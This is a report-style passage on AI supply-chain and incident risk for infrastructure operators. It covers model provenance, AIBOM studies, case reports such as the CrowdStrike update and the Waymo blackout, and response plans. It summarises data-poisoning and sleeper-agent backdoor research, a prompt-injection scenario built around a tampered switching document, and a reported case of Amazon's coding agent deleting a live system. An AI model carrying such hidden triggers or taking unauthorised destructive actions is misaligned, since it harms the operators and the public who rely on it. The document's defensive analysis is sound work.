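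Signatures were very rare when researchers last counted them. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders also had trouble checking those signatures because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys (*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, 2024). These counts predate the OpenSSF format and don't cover catalogues such as NVIDIA's, where every model has a signature. Whether an operator can verify a model thus depends heavily on where the vendor got it.

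In the largest study of documentation, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a free tool on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool builds an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from whatever the publisher has posted. The average file scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69.

| Information | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
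|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The score of 54 overstates how informative the files are. Twenty of the 100 points are for items such as the format version and serial number, which every file had. Almost every file also had a description, but all but 211 of these descriptions were placeholders. A buyer who only checks whether fields are filled in would therefore learn very little.

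Some of the zeros are probably due more to the tool than to the publishers. It is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 popular models came with a statement of intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. About 84% of the models generate text, so the results also provide little evidence about models that predict pump failures.

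Of the models whose publisher had linked a research paper and named the datasets, 49% listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. An operator could use the paper and datasets as a quick first filter, though they don't necessarily cause the better documentation.

### Why a known origin is not enough

A base model can misbehave even if its developer is honest, its signature is valid and its AIBOM is complete, because the developer may not know what the model learned from its training data.

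*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed a few poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a short trigger phrase and ended in random words. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

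The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but was unreliable with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so it would have taken over 5,000 poisoned documents to attack it if the attack needed a fixed share of the data. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. Buying a bigger model therefore doesn't obviously reduce the risk, and a developer can hardly read billions of documents to find 250.

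Gibberish is a mild harm, though, because an operator whose assistant starts producing random words will stop using it. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model recommend a plausible but unsafe switching action, or that the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

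More harmful hidden behaviour is possible with more control over training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an acceptance test whose prompts gave the year as 2023 would not have detected it.

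*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that detects poisoned models without prior knowledge of the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tries those fragments as inputs and looks for the characteristic changes that a trigger causes in the model's internal attention patterns and outputs. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models. But it needs the model's weights, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't have, and it works better on triggers that produce a fixed response than on ones that cause varied harm, such as subtly flawed code. A clean scan is useful evidence that a model hasn't been poisoned, but it can't certify the model.

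A model of known origin may also be unsafe without being poisoned, because it may do its job badly. An operator therefore still needs test results. Evidence of origin shows that the installed files are the ones the testers used, so the operator can apply those results to the right model.

### When many operators depend on one model

An operator can check its suppliers thoroughly and still share them with the rest of the sector. Thapa and colleagues call the result common-mode risk, meaning that otherwise independent organisations can fail together.

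Suppose 20 utilities each use an AI system that fails on one day in 1,000. If a share β of these failures comes from something they all have in common, and the rest are independent, the probability that all *n* systems fail on the same day is approximately

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^n$$

where *p* is the probability that one system fails. Safety engineers use the same idea, the beta factor, for duplicate equipment. With no common cause, all 20 systems will practically never fail together. If 5% of failures are common, it happens on one day in 20,000, or about once in 55 years. If all 20 utilities rely on the same cloud service and it causes every failure, it happens about every three years. The average number of failures is the same in each case. A utility can't see the difference in its own records, since its system fails one day in 1,000 regardless.

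Twenty simultaneous failures can do far more harm than 20 at different times. Neighbouring utilities normally lend each other staff and capacity, but they may have none to spare when they all fail together, and one vendor's support team can't attend to 20 control rooms at once.

The risk also depends on whether operators use a hosted model or download their own copies. With a hosted model, an outage or a bad update can affect every customer within minutes, as a faulty security update did to computers worldwide in 2024, but the vendor can also repair the service for everyone at once. Downloaded models don't share outages, but they can share a flaw that each operator then has to find and fix in its own copies.

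*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's was the largest such family on the site. Nobody knows how many of these models infrastructure operators use, and fine-tuning may remove some inherited flaws. But with so many models derived from Qwen, an operator who buys from two vendors for diversity may get the same base model twice. An AI system and the AI monitor meant to catch its mistakes may also share a base model.

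### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Shared dependence has become a political issue in the United States. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The investigation began in April, according to the official announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

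The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, and replacing it can take months. The chairmen also warn that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

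Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's 12 recommendations include creating an AIBOM and barring Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The three companies the committees examined were the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery service DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of them runs a power grid or a water plant, so the case studies don't show how widely infrastructure operators use these models.

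The main counter-argument is that the developer of a downloaded model has less power over the user than a phone network's supplier or any hosted AI service does. The operator can inspect the files, test them for as long as it likes and run them on a computer with no internet connection. The developer can't read the operator's data, change the model or switch it off. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes the committees' finding that Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on a US provider's infrastructure, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes many Chinese models as needing relatively little computing power and suiting many kinds of deployment, which makes them attractive to a plant that wants to keep its AI on site.

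This argument is strong on data and outages but weaker on behaviour. Nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do in every situation. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of cases under neutral conditions. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage. A normal evaluation would not have mentioned Tibet, which supports the chairmen's warning. But CrowdStrike could run these tests on its own copy of the model because the weights were public.

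An operator that downloads a model still depends on the developer for improvements and fixes. The chairmen write that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If an operator lost access to newer versions, it could keep running the one it has, but without updates, possibly for the many years the plant equipment remains in service.

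For an operator, a model's country of origin is one piece of evidence among several. An operator can easily write a ban on models from certain countries into a contract, but can't enforce it against a renamed model with no record of its ancestry. The ban also does nothing about untested behaviour in models from other countries. The authority the operator gives a model matters at least as much as its country of origin.

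### Measures an operator could use

An operator would learn more from three figures than from a statement that its supply chain is "secure". All three are proposed measures, and there seem to be no published results for infrastructure operators.

The simplest measurement is the share of components whose origin the operator has verified. A component counts only if the operator has checked its signature against the expected publisher, or has an equally good record of where it came from. If 57 of an assistant's 60 components pass, the share is 95%, but the other three could be the base model, its training data and the search index. The operator should therefore report models, data and indexes separately from software libraries. It should also look for components missing from the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), because a vendor can raise the share by leaving out unverified ones.

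The time it takes to find every affected installation has to be measured in a drill. Someone announces that a certain version of a base model is faulty, and staff search for every copy. The measurement ends when the last copy is found, including any that staff missed and a later, independent check found. If staff find nine of 12 copies in two hours and the last is found after three weeks, the result is three weeks. CISA states that SBOMs make this search much faster but gives no figures.

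Searching by hash will miss copies of a model that have been fine-tuned or compressed to run on a smaller computer, because both processes change the weights and therefore the hash. The operator can find such copies only if somebody recorded which model they came from, so the ancestry entry in the AIBOM may be the most useful one in an emergency. Many operators would be poorly prepared for this search, since most in Honeywell's survey lacked a complete inventory even of their OT equipment.

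Rollback time runs from the decision to return to an earlier version until that version is running, its hashes match and it has passed its acceptance tests. The plant relies on its fallback in the meantime. Staff may also have to restore the earlier settings, libraries and documents, because an old model may not work with new ones. The operator can roll back a hosted model only if the vendor still offers the old version, so the contract should settle how long the vendor will keep it available.

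Rolling back doesn't help if the flaw was there from the start, as with a poisoned base model. The operator then has to replace the model. If that takes months, as the House chairmen expect, the fallback has to last that long too.

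## Case reports of failures in infrastructure services

A good case report can give containment times to the minute, where surveys give ranges of hours or days, and can show how one failure led to the next. Public records are detailed enough to reconstruct most of a timeline for two recent incidents, the faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024 and the behaviour of Waymo's driverless taxis during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. The public records on Amazon's outages involving AI tools and on the 2026 attacks on American water systems lack the necessary times, but they help in judging how much AI contributed to a failure.

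### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and monitors it for intruders. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a small data file describing new patterns of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file crashed more than eight million computers in those 78 minutes.

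This was not an AI failure. CrowdStrike's software includes machine-learning models, but the company describes the patterns in the file as separate from them. The case is relevant because vendors can update AI products remotely in the same way.

A validation program should have rejected the file but had a bug of its own. CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of content in March and released four earlier files of the same type without trouble, so it trusted the check and did not stagger the release. But it did release new versions of the software itself, including the AI models, in stages, and it let customers stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the data files, so computers running an older version could still crash.

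A faster withdrawal would have helped less than a staged release. Each computer crashed when it loaded the file, so nobody could intervene on individual machines in time. At the average rate, halving the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the file would still have left about four million computers crashed. If the company had first sent the file to a random 1% of computers and waited two hours, about 80,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike afterwards promised staged releases and more customer control.

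Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Many could not run long enough to download a correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand on each machine. The company later reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the release. Healthcare Brew reports that 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, and staff switched to paper. They then had to update the electronic records.

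By the CSIRO criteria, the worst failure was in supply-chain risk, because customers could not hold back the update or easily reverse it. Containment took 78 minutes from onset, but CrowdStrike's review does not give the time when the company noticed the problem, so outsiders cannot separate detection from the later stages. Incident response was mixed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update fairly quickly but recovery was slow, and staff at the hospital group had a fallback they could use. The case provides no evidence on explainability or adversarial robustness, since it did not involve an AI output or an attacker.

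### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

The Waymo incident is the only one of these cases in which AI directly controlled physical equipment. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from that week, explains that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

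The time budget for the invented water plant set approval time at a fixed 240 seconds. In San Francisco, approval time depended on how many cars requested it at once. Waymo has not published its figures, but suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request and can together answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly, but at 25, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next will wait seven and a half minutes in an intersection. A safeguard that works for one car can therefore fail for a fleet when a single event causes every car to request approval at once.

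Several records together give a timeline. Waymo (2026) answered questions from California's utilities regulator, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the agency's reply on behalf of the city's emergency services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's text messages. The start time of the power cut comes from ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), although Waymo detected some dark traffic signals from noon.

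| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1:09 p.m. | Power fails for about 130,000 customers | ThaiCERT |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still operating and is monitoring the situation | Mass Transit |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal | Waymo |
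| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-CEO about a blocked fire engine | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of problem vehicles peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-CEO tells the mayor that all locations are clear | Mass Transit |
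| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out | Waymo |

Containment took between 55 minutes and just over six hours, depending on which events mark the start and the end. The 55-minute figure runs from the surge in requests to the suspension of service. The suspension stopped new trips but did not clear the streets, and most reports of stranded cars came afterwards. The six-hour figure starts with the car at the substation, which may have been an isolated case, since Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours.

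The backlog itself lasted, by the fairest estimate, from about 5:00 p.m. to 8:24 p.m., or nearly three and a half hours. The end point is uncertain because the co-CEO wrote that staff had cleared the reported locations before 7:00 p.m. and failed to tell the mayor, but also that they were still finding new locations.

Waymo has not said when its staff first noticed the surge. It has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which suggests that it previously relied on slower ways of detecting them.

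Incident response failed most clearly at the hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA also reports that six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Waymo therefore had reason to know that the hotline lacked the staff it needed for a citywide emergency.

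Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for fewer confirmations there, which shortens the queue of requests by letting the cars decide more on their own. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, supports that direction and told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams without the extra confirmation. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should require proof that the company can handle an earthquake. The two positions are compatible, because cars that ask less often need to be shown to judge dark intersections well enough alone, and an earthquake that also damages roads and phone networks would be a much harder test than a power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another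 Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's promised changes did not convince city supervisors at a hearing in March.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used.

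Amazon rejects this account. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only the service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it.

The public record gives a duration but no times for onset, detection or containment. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* states that AWS wrote an internal report but never released it, and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention.

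The two explanations conflict less than Amazon's denial implies. Overly broad permissions can explain how the agent was able to make the deletion, while its own choice can explain why it did so. An engineer with the same permissions might have made the same mistake, but the agent's role still matters. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which addresses the permissions problem. Regardless of who was to blame, operators can prevent an agent from carrying out a deletion by mistake if they allow it only to propose deletions.

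A second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked customers out of checkout. The main allegation again comes from the Financial Times, as cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). According to the newspaper, an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI.

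Amazon's wording is consistent with both versions. A change can be AI-assisted even if a person wrote every line of it, and the newspaper's allegation covered a longer period than the week Amazon discusses. Without the incident records, an outsider can't tell how many changes the deleted phrase referred to.

Amazon connects only one incident to AI, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The incident resembles the CSIRO team's example of a grid assistant that relies on a bad document, although it involved a shopping website rather than critical infrastructure, and nobody had to tamper with the wiki. The team wants such advice to appear with its source and date, which might have prompted the engineer to check it.

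### Attacks on water systems that did not need AI

Attackers hit more than 100 American water and wastewater systems in July 2026, by CISA's count. Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that utilities had often connected their controllers directly to cellular modems, which put the controllers on the public internet. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). Such changes can lock staff out of their equipment. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities switched to manual operation and told residents to boil their water.

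Basic security failures explain these attacks better than AI does. Anyone who finds an exposed controller with a default password, or with none, can get in without AI. Attackers might use AI to find such devices faster, but the remedy would be the same. CISA advises taking the controllers off the public internet as soon as possible, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*. A utility should do this before it buys an AI intrusion detector.

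The attackers' identity is less certain. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes Iran-linked groups as the suspects, but in late August the US government had not formally attributed the campaign.

No utility appears to have published when it noticed the intrusion, contained it and returned to normal. The reports show that some utilities could fall back on manual operation, which is one part of the incident-response criterion, but not how long they could have kept it up or how many others tried and failed. A boil-water notice is ambiguous evidence, because a utility may issue one as a precaution when it can no longer confirm that its water is safe.

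### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of technology failures raised suspicions of AI involvement, with little direct evidence. Microsoft's email service failed, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. Within days, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade.

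A cluster of outages is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. If serious outages happen independently and average one a week, the chance of five or more in any given week is only about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week is about 17% over a year and more than half over five years. News coverage also exaggerates clusters, because after two large failures journalists report a third that they might otherwise have ignored.

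According to the official statement, there is no evidence of a shared trigger, but a shared pressure could still have made separate failures more likely. One plausible pressure is the rush to patch software as AI tools find many more flaws, because hurried fixes can break things. *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) describes this pressure alongside a more ordinary explanation, the age of systems such as the aviation agency's. The NSA outage has the clearest connection, because the US director of national intelligence attributed it to such patching.

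This kind of link is statistical, so the timeline of a single outage can't confirm it or rule it out. A better test would compare the share of outages that followed a security patch before and after AI began finding large numbers of flaws. If the share stayed the same while the number of patches multiplied, the rush to patch would be a poor explanation. The difference between the two kinds of link matters to a plant operator because cutting off an AI system does nothing about a faulty patch to conventional software, even if AI found the flaw that the patch was meant to fix.

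### Which failures become public

Case reports can show how failures happened and their timing, but not how often AI fails. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many AI systems were running, for how long, and how many failures went unreported. Waymo's failure became public partly because it happened in the street, in front of people with phones. If a model gives bad advice in a control room at night, few people see it, and their employer may prefer to keep it quiet.

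Journalists' interest in AI can make outages involving AI seem more common than they are. If AI plays a part in 5% of outages, and the press is ten times as likely to cover those outages as others, about a third of the outages in the news will involve AI.

Companies also choose which numbers to release. Three days after the power cut, Waymo wrote in a blog post that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but it did not give the number of stops. In January, the company treated the stoppage data as confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on its silence. Three weeks later, Waymo told the regulator that 829 cars had operated in the affected area and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

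These figures don't give a failure rate. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so dividing the total by the number of dark signals would be misleading. The figures also don't show how much longer than two minutes each stop lasted. The city wants the duration and location of each stop, which would let it work out how many mattered to emergency services.

The city's records are also incomplete because, according to SFMTA, staff were too busy to record everything. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city found at least four cases in which emergency workers had moved Waymo's cars by hand, while Waymo knew of two.

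Figures can also change as people repeat them. A summary of the March hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although Waymo had 829 cars in the area. The writer evidently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Anyone using such a report to judge an AI system should check the original filing to see what was counted.

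## Incident-response plans and exercises for AI failures

An operator that rehearses an AI failure can time its own response instead of relying on what other companies choose to publish. It can start from its existing plan for cyberattacks, since many of the steps are the same. NIST's general guide to such plans is SP 800-61, now in its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025). NIST (2025) wrote in its announcement of the revision that all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) play vital roles in incident response. The early functions matter a great deal for AI, because an operator that didn't negotiate access to a vendor's logs before signing the contract may not get it during an emergency.

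### How AI failures differ from ordinary cyber incidents

In an ordinary cyber incident, responders usually isolate a machine or an account. But an AI assistant can run on a healthy server, under a legitimate account, and still give dangerous advice because it has read one altered manual. Reinstalling the server wouldn't help, because the new copy would read the same manual. Thapa and colleagues therefore want response plans to cover models, data, prompts, outputs, retrieval sources, tool permissions and decision authority. The table gives examples of how staff might isolate these parts.

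| Suspect part | How to isolate it | What staff can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Return to an earlier version or switch it off | Fine-tuned copies in other products |
| Standing instructions (the hidden text that tells the model how to behave) | Restore the last approved text | Changes the vendor made without telling anyone |
| Document store | Block the document and rebuild the search index | Passages that the assistant has copied into tickets or saved conversations |
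| Tool permission | Disable the assistant's account | Open sessions and queued commands |

Responders also like to reproduce a fault before they try to fix it, which is difficult if the model's answers vary. If the altered manual leads to unsafe advice with probability *q* each time someone asks the question, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* = 5%, an engineer who asks three times has a 14% chance of seeing the unsafe advice. A 95% chance takes 59 attempts. If the vendor has updated the model since the incident, even 59 normal answers are weak evidence about the version that failed.

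The operator may have a record of only the question and the answer. A vendor that hosts the assistant probably holds the rest, including the exact model version, standing instructions, retrieved passages and tool calls, and may delete these records on its own schedule. If tampering with documents stays hidden as long as the intrusions in Mandiant's cases (a median of 14 days), a vendor that keeps logs for two weeks will have deleted the earliest records in about half the cases by the time the tampering is discovered.

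The cause of an AI failure can be hard to find even with full records. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) points out that an AI system's behaviour depends closely on where it runs and on what data, and that faults can enter through data updates, retraining or the response to an earlier incident. Since responding to an incident can introduce new faults, there is good reason to test a repaired system as thoroughly as a new one.

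### A response to the tampered document

Thapa and colleagues list what a response playbook should contain but don't put the steps in order. The following sequence, with invented times, applies their list to the grid assistant that retrieves a tampered document. On Tuesday, an attacker alters a switching procedure in the document store. At 14:00 on Friday, the assistant recommends opening a circuit breaker, and the control room's conventional software shows that this would overload a neighbouring line.

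1. The operator rejects the advice and reports it, even though nothing has happened to the grid. Security tools may show nothing unusual, so the plan should treat one unexplained unsafe recommendation as enough to start a response.
2. At 14:10, the shift manager freezes the assistant's permissions. It can no longer use tools, write tickets or pass text to other programs. Nobody restarts it or deletes the document yet, since either could destroy evidence.
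3. An engineer copies the question, the answer, the retrieved passages, the model version and settings, and the document's editing history. The engineer also asks the vendor in writing to keep its logs.
4. Meanwhile, the control room falls back on its ordinary procedures, because the grid still needs a switching decision. Staff must use a copy of the procedure from before Tuesday. A printout from Thursday would contain the same false instructions.
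5. Staff search the logs for every answer since Tuesday that used the document, and for other programs that read it. They find that a maintenance planning tool also used it, and they block the document there at 19:00. They also review any switching actions that followed the earlier answers.
6. The operator notifies the vendor, other organisations that use the same source, and any authority that requires a report.
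7. Staff restore the earlier document, rebuild the search index and repeat the original question many times. They also give the tampered version to an isolated copy of the assistant, because restoring the document does nothing about the assistant's tendency to believe a false one. If the tests go well, the assistant returns with permission to read and advise but not to use tools.

The freeze came ten minutes after detection, but the planning tool kept using the false procedure until 19:00. Containment therefore took five hours from detection, although an operator that measured only to the freeze would report ten minutes. If the first unsafe answer in the logs came at 09:00 on Wednesday, containment took 58 hours from onset.

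The order of the second and third steps depends on the assistant's authority. If it only advises, staff can leave it running for a few minutes while an engineer copies its current session, which may disappear when the session ends. If it can open circuit breakers itself, staff should cut it off at once, even if that means losing the session. Automatic logging outside the assistant would preserve the record without delaying the cutoff.

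The plan must also specify who may freeze the assistant. Thapa and colleagues list unclear responsibility between vendor and operator among the weaknesses in their example. For an assistant that only advises, the shift manager could reasonably have standing permission to freeze it, since a needless freeze does little harm if the control room can work without it. Intervening needlessly in an AI system that controls equipment could disturb the service, so that decision needs more thought in advance.

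### Attacks and malfunctions

On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. In the opening presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked whether AI incidents are different and whether existing guidance is enough. They proposed separating attacks on AI systems, for example through prompt injection, data poisoning or a compromised supplier, from harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of an AI system. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

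The tampered procedure belongs in the first category. If the assistant had relied on an outdated procedure, as Amazon's AI tool did with an old internal wiki, the incident would belong in the second. The operator would see the same bad advice in both cases and might need days to tell them apart. The first four steps of the response should therefore be the same for attacks and malfunctions. Separate playbooks would make staff choose one before they know the cause.

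The distinction between an attack and a malfunction becomes useful later, when investigators have to find out what else an attacker reached or whether a malfunctioning model fails in the same way elsewhere.

The working definitions also treat near misses differently. An attack counts as an incident if it "imminently jeopardizes" the system's security, but a malfunction counts only if it has caused harm. If an operator rejects dangerous AI advice that came from an outdated document, that is not an incident under the second definition. The operator might therefore keep no record of it, and the plant would lose a chance to learn how its AI fails from a case that did no harm.

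NIST, NSA and CISA do include near misses in their voluntary practices of October 2026, written mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits, such as manipulating physical equipment without authorisation. An incident caused primarily by prompt injection doesn't count, because the agent is following an attacker's instructions. The agencies advise building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, running drills, and verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. An infrastructure operator could adopt all of this advice however it classifies the incident.

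NIST published the workshop's findings in November 2026 as Internal Report (IR) 8621. Besides the update of SP 800-61, the report lists these areas for future work: collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users. The participants identified much the same gaps as Thapa and colleagues did from the literature. This agreement makes the gaps more credible, but a workshop collects experts' opinions and cannot show that a particular response procedure works.

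Raunak and Cihon list seven existing resources, including SP 800-61 and the *Incident Response Approach Book* from Japan's AI Safety Institute. In a presentation, Turri proposed borrowing from aviation, where investigators collect reports systematically and staff can report confidentially. Turri suggests a mandatory, federally overseen repository of AI incidents, linked to a register of AI systems set up before any incident occurs. Such a register would help supply the number of systems in use, which the public case reports of failures leave out.

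### Reporting deadlines

Several laws and rules already set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. The table lists the main ones for infrastructure operators and their AI suppliers.

| Rule | Who reports | When the clock starts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Awareness of a serious incident | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for most others | High-risk duties for infrastructure start in December 2027 |
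| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Operators in listed sectors | Awareness of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller notification in 72 hours; final report within a month of that notification | Applies through national laws |
| NERC CIP-008 | Electricity companies with medium- or high-impact systems | Determination that the incident is reportable | 1 hour; for attempted compromises, the end of the next day | In force |
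| CIRCIA, a US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | Operators the rule covers | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Needs a final rule to take effect |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
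| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Determination that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

For infrastructure disruption, the two-day reporting limit in Article 73 of the AI Act applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible, and it is debatable whether a six-hour blackout qualifies. A grid assistant that only informs staff would probably not be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so Article 73 wouldn't apply to it. If a provider is already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, the article requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, not infrastructure disruption as such.

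CIRCIA became law in 2022, and CISA proposed the detailed rule in 2024. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. The 72-hour reporting requirement will not apply until a final rule takes effect.

The rules also differ on malfunctions. CIP-008 covers malicious acts and suspicious events, so it wouldn't require a utility to report a model that simply gave bad advice. The AI Act explicitly covers malfunctions. The California and New York laws cover severe harms from the most advanced models and put the reporting duty on the model's developer. The developer of the grid assistant's base model probably wouldn't have to report one altered switching procedure to either state, and might never hear of it.

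All of these deadlines apply to notification, not containment. Each period runs from when somebody becomes aware of the incident, or reaches a conclusion about it, until a report arrives. A utility could take ten days to decide that an incident is reportable under CIP-008, report it 40 minutes later and meet the deadline while the attacker is still in its network. A regulator could find out how quickly operators contain AI failures by asking for the times of onset, detection and containment in the final report.

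Reporting can interfere with the response. The one-hour deadline falls when the few people able to report may be trying to keep the grid stable, so the plan should assign reporting to someone who isn't needed in the control room. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to repair the system quickly should therefore preserve an exact copy first and have its notification ready.

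### Operating in isolation

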